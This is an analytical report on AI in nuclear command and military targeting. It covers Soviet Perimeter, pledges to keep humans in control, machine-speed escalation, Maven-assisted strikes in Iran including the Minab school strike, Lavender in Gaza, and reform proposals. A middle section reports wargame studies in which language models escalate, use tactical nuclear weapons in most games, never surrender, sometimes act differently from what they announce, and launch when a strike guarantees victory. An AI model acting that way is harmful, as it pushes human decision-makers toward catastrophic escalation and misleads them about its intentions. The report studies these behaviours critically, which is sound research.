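The Hudson Institute points out that no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear catastrophe. The safeguards worked in all three incidents, but it is harder to say how often they would have worked under worse conditions.

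### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union found a partly automated answer to the shortage of time. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. Former Soviet officers described it after the Cold War, and their accounts differ in some details, but it worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched Perimeter on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
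3. If they found them, the system checked whether it could still reach the high command.
4. If it could not, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

In the Soviet Perimeter system, software helped determine who had the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but people in a bunker still had to order the launch. Soviet designers considered a version with no one in the bunker, but the leadership rejected it.

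Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who was unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that the country could retaliate even if he died. Winnefeld sees the same advantage in a delayed response. But the decision could then fall to a few junior officers who would know very little about what had happened, and it is unclear how free they would have been to refuse. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone who did not know about it. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

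### Promises to keep humans in control

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress declared in its annual defence law that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. This statement of policy is weaker than the ban on AI launch decisions that a Senate committee proposed in June 2026, according to Arms Control Today.

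Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some such promise, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). There is little disagreement about this in Washington either. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Peters does, however, want the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate.

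The newest promise is the November 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi that military AI decisions should involve humans. Bessent added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). A nuclear launch is surely a major military action, but "major" may exclude the small clashes that could start a crisis. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

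New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may have more room to cooperate on AI in nuclear matters than on AI or nuclear weapons separately.

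All these promises are hard to verify. An inspector can count silos but cannot see whether an officer thought about a warning before passing it on. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no one can yet verify that an advanced AI model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

Most of the promises also cover only the nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in ordinary military systems, such as Maven, could give leaders false confidence in the information behind that decision. A president could personally make every decision and still be badly misled. The American promise of 2022 is better in this respect than the joint statement with Xi because it also covers the actions that inform the president.

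### When both sides speed up

A nuclear crisis would probably start with a smaller fight, where armed forces have fewer reasons to go slowly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warned that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, governments might lose control over escalation and find it hard to end a war.

Suppose two navies have drones patrolling the same strait, and each side's drones answer any attack with 20% more force. After ten exchanges, they are using about six times the original force. If they answered with 20% less, the force would fall to about a tenth of its original level. Whether the fight grows therefore depends on the rules people gave the drones, while speed determines how long people have to notice and step in. At two seconds per exchange, ten exchanges take 20 seconds. If an officer had to approve each reply and took ten minutes, the ten exchanges would take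 more than an hour and a half, long enough for the two governments to talk.

Some writers call this kind of runaway conflict a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* cautions that researchers had done little to test such claims. One early attempt was a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) describes the scenario, in which China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had autonomous weapons.

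The human players set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to show how determined they were. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which players acted deliberately but did not intend the escalation that followed. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding opponents' signals, especially signals that they want to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game, so it can illustrate how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

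### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models, which lets them run many more games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 14 days of interaction among eight fictional nations. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now several generations old. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

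In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Each side had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

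At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used tactical ones in every game that had one. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The result is still worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model when time is short.

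All-out nuclear war was rarer than the headlines suggested. Models reached it three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose very aggressive moves, and a rule that sometimes replaced a player's nuclear move with a more extreme one, to represent an accident, turned them into all-out war. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises Payne for sometimes glossing over this, and adds that both games ended immediately, so the model had no chance to react to the accident.

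The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a real leader would also have to consider the destruction of cities.

The nearest thing to a replication of Payne's study suggests that such rules matter a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave two AI-controlled states a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. That side turned to nuclear weapons only when the researchers told it to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede that they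 cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

Two larger experiments tested single decisions instead of whole games. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Five models launched in nearly every condition.

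GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis, with no score | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a long game that rewarded the more forceful side | 64% of games (tactical weapons) |
| Touchent | Make one last move, with a launch certain to win | 100% of runs in English |

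These percentages measure different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include it. That is still well short of 95%, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from the goals and rules.

### What simulations can show about real commands

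None of these experiments can show how likely a nuclear war is. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on wargames, argue more broadly in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026) that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would run a war. They suspect that models escalate partly because writing on nuclear strategy deals far more with threats and resolve than with how to back down or live with defeat. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also finds that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation, and describes work with more concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030.

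But data about language models are useful if staffs use the models as advisers. For that purpose, the most important result may be their inconsistency, which an officer who asked a question only once would not see. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of the time a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question.

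Small changes in the instructions can also affect how often a model launches. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English but kept the question in English, launches fell from 93% to 37%. A staff that edits its prompt template could change the advice it gets without realizing it.

A consistent model can still give bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in Jensen's crisis scenarios and also the most likely to choose nuclear use. League and Dawson compare running a biased model a thousand times to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. They propose running one unchanging model several hundred times while varying the goals and the way it chooses moves. It would also help to test officers for automation bias in such crises, as a force could with targeting software, because a model that often suggests nuclear threats is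 much less dangerous if officers reliably ignore it.

### Circuit breakers and their limit

Fast machines already react to one another in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading was busier, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which made trading look busier, so the first program sold even faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators published this explanation that September, though economists still argue about how much of the crash the program caused.

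At 2.45 pm the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares and tightened the circuit breakers that stop the whole market. A 7% fall in the main American index now normally halts trading for 15 minutes.

A navy could build something similar into its drones. After two exchanges of fire, they might stop attacking for ten minutes but keep shooting down incoming missiles. An officer could override the pause by ordering them to continue attacking. In the strait, the pause would begin four seconds into the fight.

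A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but adversaries have no shared authority that can pause both sides' weapons. If one navy's drones pause, the other's can keep firing. An enemy who knew about the pause could trigger it with a small attack and then launch a large one. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges can undo some of the damage, as they did in 2010 by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

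Two governments could agree that both sides' drones will pause, but each would have to trust the other's software. A pause by one side alone is still useful if that side's defences can withstand ten minutes of restraint. The pause also gives officers time to explain that an attack was a mistake, using a hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Without a pause, drones that exchange fire every two seconds would do so 150 times during a five-minute call.

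## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In two recent wars, AI has helped armed forces choose large numbers of targets, with people formally approving each one. Israel used such systems in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States used them in Iran from 28 February 2026. More is known about the American case, largely because a strike on a school on the first day led journalists, lawyers and the Pentagon to investigate.

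### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli system Gospel recommended buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military's AI could produce 100 targets in a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. A second system, Lavender, reportedly recommended people to attack. Most of the public detail about it comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

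According to these officers, Lavender rated how likely almost everyone in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, and it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army checked a sample, found that about 10% of the names were wrong, and approved the system for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, an officer could review 180 names an hour, of which about 18 would be mistakes. Confirming that the target was a man would catch few of these mistakes, since a program designed to identify militants will mostly select men even when it is wrong.

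The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. If this is true, officers who approved such strikes were following orders that required little restraint.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It added that officers assess proportionality separately for each strike. Both sides agree that a person approved each target but disagree about how much checking that person did. Records of review times could largely settle the disagreement, but none are public.

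### What Maven does

The American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used image recognition to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Palantir, an American software company, has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, which covers most of the kill chain. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it does, partly from a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In outline, it works like this:

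1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. An officer selects a target on the screen and moves it into a queue for commanders to consider.
4. Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack and suggests weapons and a direction of attack.
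5. A commander decides whether to strike, and the chosen unit carries out the attack.
6. Maven reviews the damage reports and produces a new list.

Stanley said that officers used to need eight or nine separate systems for this work. In CNN's account of his demonstration, carried by KTVZ, he recalled people "literally moving detections left and right" between them. Maven has kept absorbing other software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that an official said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems.

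Palantir added Anthropic's model Claude to its software in late 2024. Accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest". The practical difference may be small if busy officers start at the top of whatever list they receive.

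Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times after the war began, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old, and the software has probably improved. They also measure whether it can recognise a tank in a picture, which is different from establishing what a building is used for.

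### Thousands of targets in five weeks

NOTUS reported that American forces carried out about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had struck 5,500 targets and Israel had struck 3,400, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The White House put the American total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000. On these figures, American forces struck an average of about 460 targets a day in the first 12 days and about 290 a day after that.

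Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, said in March that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Hegseth told senators at the end of April that AI gave American forces an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, military staff had developed the target list over several years and added hundreds of entries in the weeks before the war. AI therefore did not find 1,000 new targets overnight, and on the busiest day of the war American forces relied heavily on files that people had prepared in peacetime. They had far more time to check a typical target than a calculation based on one day's new nominations would suggest, but some of the files were very old.

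### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons on the morning of 28 February. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils there at 170 to 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian force separate from the regular military, and its building had once been part of that base. Between 2013 and 2016, Iranians put up a fence between the two, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The Washington Post's analysts dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found that a play area was publicly visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, nine years before the strike.

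The evidence that American forces hit the school is very strong. The open-source investigation group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded from the pattern of damage that the school was probably hit during a precision attack on the base, so the missiles seem to have gone where their crews aimed them.

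President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had hit the school. Within days, a preliminary military inquiry pointed to an American missile and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

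Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike range from 157 to 182. The lowest comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which counted 123 children among the 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security gives at least 165. Iranian authorities reported 168 deaths in March, but Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows that their figures don't add up. The authorities announced "at least 110" dead children, then listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. The 26 teachers and four parents they also listed bring the total to 150.

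*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), by Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who proposed war torts, puts the number of deaths at 175 or more. The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media, as reported by CNN. The figure 168 also appears as the total number of deaths, so somebody may have confused the total with the number of children. Iran's internet blackout made independent counting difficult, but by every count the strike was one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades.

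The number of missiles that hit the school is also unclear. Just Security describes three strikes on the compound, while the UN mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school itself. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second struck that room. Anyone watching between the strikes may have had a chance to stop the later ones, but if the crews had programmed all the missiles in advance, nobody was in a position to notice the children.

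### How the school stayed on the list

The causes are less certain because journalists have pieced them together mostly from anonymous officials. Several outlets agree that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still had the building coded as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used that code to prepare coordinates and reportedly did not check it against recent pictures.

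The agency had not made Iran's navy a priority, The New York Times reported, because its analysts concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Trump then made the navy one of the war's main targets, so the sites that analysts had examined least often were among the first that American forces attacked.

One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

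CNN's sources made a more serious allegation in July. They said the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly warned that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date and needed re-verifying, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. There were three sources, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of them said commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

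These warnings apparently flagged the information as old but did not identify the building as a school, so the commanders may not have known that children were inside. If the sources are right, however, they did know that nobody had recently checked what was in the building.

### An investigation that nobody has published

After a strike, American forces normally assess the damage in three stages. Cohen reports that in this case they finished the first two within a week and found that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to give a fuller account of what happened. Central Command had not asked for this stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

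Officials gave CNN conflicting explanations. One US official said that the formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage and that both could not run at once. Another source said that both could have run at once and that "the Pentagon was in damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The assessment angered Trump and Hegseth, and the agency's director later lost his job. That gave officials a reason to avoid another such assessment, though it doesn't prove that they did so deliberately.

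The general submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command kept it. The US official who said the investigation replaced the third stage told CNN that the delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further examination. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved in the strike, including for commanders who were still attacking Iran and might have learned from the interviews.

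About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Trump said in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to name a release date by the 26th, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report does not appear to have become public by early December.

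### Five explanations for the strike

People have blamed the strike on outdated data, skipped checks, the pace of operations, cuts to civilian-harm staff, and AI. More than one of these may have contributed, and each should have left different evidence in the Pentagon's records.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Mistaken strikes are most common among sites with the oldest entries | The age of the entry for every site struck |
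| Skipped verification | Someone bypassed a warning that covered this site, and re-verified sites had fewer mistakes | The log of the target-development software |
| Tempo | Staff dropped checks to meet a deadline, and mistakes per 100 strikes were highest in the first days | Planning messages, and mistakes counted by day |
| Fewer civilian-harm staff | The full team would have reviewed the site, and used to catch such errors | The team's work before and after the cuts |
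| AI | Maven put the building on the list or moved it up, or officers checked it less because Maven recommended it | The date of its first nomination, and a rerun of the list without Maven |

The mistake almost certainly would not have happened without the old entry, since nobody has suggested that American officers would have attacked a building they knew to be a school. But the entry is only part of the explanation. Every large database has old entries, and in Syria in the 2010s some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, so a force needs to check an entry before it fires.

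Skipped verification is therefore a better explanation, if CNN's sources are right. Verifying the targets would also have taken fairly little work. If the software had flagged all 1,000 first-day targets and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each entry with a recent picture, fifty analysts could have finished in a ten-hour day. But good analysts may have been hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a "moribund" career and that he could barely fill such posts in 2017. He still thought there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence.

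Speed matters here mainly as the reason for skipping the checks. Nobody had to decide about the school in seconds, because it was a fixed site and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. They may have had good military reasons to choose that day, such as surprise, and to hit many targets at once before the Iranians could disperse. But a commander who ran out of time could have attacked the recently verified sites first and left the old entries until the next day, when most of the buildings would still have been there.

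Staff cuts probably removed one more chance to catch the mistake. Newswav reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, with a handful of posts restored for the war. Wes Bryant, the former adviser on civilian harm, argues that this wasted months of preparation. He helped build the programme, so he has some stake in defending it, but checking for schools beside military bases was the team's job. It is less clear whether ten people would have checked this site among thousands.

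Sources disagree about AI's role in the strike. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same from its own sources. According to Klare, however, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though Klare also calls AI's role unclear. David Petraeus, the retired general who led the coalition in Afghanistan, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a human had made the final decision. This was his own view, not a finding of the inquiry.

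These accounts can partly be reconciled. If Maven listed the building based on the agency's old code, a human error from years ago would have reached the commander looking like a current recommendation. Just Security warns that software can "launder" a bad entry by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. An officer might question a ten-year-old typed record but accept the same record on a modern screen. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether that happened.

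Crootof blames the Pentagon rather than AI. She compares Minab with a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. Just Security adds the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which officials blamed on an outdated map. American forces made all three of these earlier mistakes without a language model.

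But these cases do not show that AI is harmless, because it also changes how many targets a force can attack. Suppose one entry in 1,000 on a target list wrongly describes a school or clinic as military. A force that strikes 50 sites from the list will probably hit none of the mislabeled ones, while a force that strikes 13,000 will hit about 13, even if its officers are just as careful with each. Semafor similarly argues that automation could cause deadly errors at scale even if autonomous weapons turned out to be safer on average.

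On the evidence so far, commanders in a hurry most likely skipped checks that would have exposed an outdated database entry. The software log would be the best test. If it contains no warning for the Minab site, the case against the commanders is much weaker, and more of the blame falls on the agency that kept the database.

### The September testimony on human approval

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control. They worried that AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned about this software as well as weapons that choose their own targets.

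The hearing was probably the one that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission's witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, and the papers submitted to it include Abraham's article on Lavender.

Many officers instead draw the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that this is the critical distinction. Lavender and Maven both passed that test, since neither fired a weapon. The test is useful for deciding who has authority, but an officer with authority may still exercise very little judgment, for example by approving a name in 20 seconds.

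The witnesses' warning about time closely matches what Abraham's sources describe in Gaza. It applies less well to Minab, because slower approvals would not have helped an officer who saw only the old code.

Ordinary tests of AI models would not reveal either problem. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that such tests show little about how people use a model under stress in a military hierarchy, where staff may rely on it too much (automation bias) or gradually lose their own skills. To find the Minab error, a test would have had to include the database, the software and the officers together, with some out-of-date building entries on the list.

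### Where doctrine was missing and where nobody followed it

American forces attacked Iran at a very high rate on the first day and kept up a high rate for weeks, so doctrine did not hold back their tempo. If anything, commanders neglected the warnings that accompany doctrine's case for speed. The Marine Corps' manual tells leaders not to rush when time is not the limiting factor, and time was hardly the limiting factor for a building that analysts had first recorded more than a decade earlier.

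American joint targeting doctrine has a good rule for restraint. Just Security explains that it requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so that officers do not simply accept a label from a database. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence breached the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. If the reporting is right, officers did not follow the targeting doctrine.

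But the doctrine did not require "target vetting", an important check in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether Central Command did this vetting. A legal review was not an adequate substitute, because a lawyer who received the same outdated label would have had no reason to object. In Gaza, by contrast, the problem Abraham's sources described was that the army had set the permitted number of civilian deaths very high, and its officers kept within that limit.

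The American military also had rules for accountability. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's law of war manual requires an investigation of alleged violations, and an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs makes reporting them mandatory. Under those rules, the Pentagon opened an inquiry and apparently wrote a report, but nine months after the strike, it has not publicly named anyone responsible or explained what they did.

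The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but a conviction normally requires intent, and Just Security doubts that prosecutors could show it. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because negligence is enough. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person knew, or should have known, of a duty to check the target and failed to carry it out. Just Security wrote this before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. A record of the warnings' contents and who bypassed them would be much stronger evidence for such a charge than an old entry that dozens of people had failed to correct.

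The Pentagon also had too few people to apply its rules on AI. In 2022 it assigned one office to oversee the responsible use of AI across the armed forces. By February 2026, the month the war began, that office had filled three of its ten posts, according to a government audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A fully staffed office could have asked before the war whether Maven showed officers the age of the data behind each target, though it might still have missed one wrong entry in Minab.

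## Proposed ways to combine the three

In Iran, and reportedly in Gaza, people formally approved targets that turned out to be mistakes. Reform proposals therefore try to change when people decide, what they check beforehand, or what evidence they leave. Members of Congress have put several of these ideas into bills, and in November 2026 governments agreed to start drafting international rules.

### Permission limited by area, time and target type

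A commander who cannot approve every shot can still decide where a weapon may fire, for how long and at which targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended such limits in 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Directive 3000.09 already calls for a weapon to stay within the area and time its commander intended, but it sets no maximum for either.

Tight limits on search area and time matter because a drone that sees more objects has more chances to misjudge one. Suppose two lorries an hour cross each square kilometre of a valley, and the drone's software mistakes one lorry in 500 for a rocket launcher. If the drone searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, it sees about 10 lorries and makes a mistaken attack in about one mission in 50. If the same drone searches 100 square kilometres for five hours with the same software, it sees 1,000 lorries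 and makes about two mistaken attacks per mission.

The commander can also cap the number of attacks. A drone that needs new authorisation after each attack can destroy only one lorry before somebody checks what it hit. The cap works much like a circuit breaker, except that the commander imposes it on his own side and needs nobody else's agreement.

This proposal reduces tempo the least of all the proposals. The commander does most of the thinking before the launcher appears, so the drone can then attack within seconds. The order also shows afterwards who chose the area and what they knew about it. However, the force loses some targets. The drone can't attack a launcher 200 metres outside the boundary, and it can't use its initiative as a captain could under mission command.

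But the facts behind the permission can change quickly. An analyst may find the valley's roads empty at noon, and families fleeing the town may fill them by half past twelve. The commander could make the permission expire every 15 minutes unless an analyst looks again, but that takes staff and a working radio link, which the force is often short of.

Commanders under pressure may also set very broad limits. An order to attack "military vehicles" across half a country for three weeks specifies an area, a period and a target type, but it restrains very little. Doctrine would need to set maximums for different kinds of terrain and name the officer who can approve exceptions. Someone would also have to test the limits where the force will use them, since Patriot's rules suited one kind of fight and failed badly in another.

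### Authority that shifts with tempo and risk

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University argue that human approval just before a strike comes too late. Software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving people with few options. For example, if software has sent the only nearby drone to another valley, an officer can approve or reject a strike on a launcher beside a farmhouse but can no longer watch the house first. Requiring human approval for every earlier step as well would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

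Their alternative, "synthesized command and control", builds the commander's intent into the software as limits and priorities that shape all its decisions. Authority would then move between three arrangements as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) explains that a human in the loop suits decisions that commit a force or could escalate a conflict, while a human on the loop suits fast action. She adds a human "near the loop", who continuously influences how the software frames a problem and what thresholds it uses.

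Annett and Giordano also sketch this mathematically. They treat the software's behaviour, A(f), as a spectrum of frequencies. Low frequencies represent things that should rarely change, such as the mission's purpose, and high frequencies represent quick reactions, such as switching targets. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each kind of behaviour to suit the circumstances. In the simplest version, the system's actual behaviour is S(f) = W(f) × A(f). A commander might give target switching a weight of 0.9 on the open sea and 0.1 near a town. Annett and Giordano are also exploring fuzzy logic, which would let the system treat a situation as, say, 70% dangerous, so that control could shift gradually.

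The proposal is so far more a way of thinking about control than a working design. Annett and Giordano report no trials, and it is unclear how anyone would turn an instruction like "avoid the farms" into a weight. But the idea of shifting authority does not depend on the mathematics, and some hypothetical cases show where it works.

| Situation | Time to decide | Doubt about the target | Who should decide |
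|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles approach a ship on the open sea | Seconds | Little | The machine, while a sailor watches |
| Analysts find an ammunition depot in a hillside | Days | Little | A person, after a full review |
| A launcher stops beside a farmhouse | Ten minutes | Some | A person, with software doing the routine checks |
| An unidentified aircraft approaches a warship | A few minutes | A lot | Tempo favours the machine, but doubt favours a person |

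The proposal does not make clear what should happen in the last of these situations, which the *Vincennes* faced. In Annett and Giordano's diagram, influence shifts from supervisors to the autonomous system as conditions become more dynamic. This makes sense against a volley of missiles, but confusing fights are also dynamic, so the machine could gain freedom when nobody is sure what is happening. Doctrine could put caution ahead of speed when the situation is unclear, except against incoming missiles. With that exception, the rule would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery mistook for a missile.

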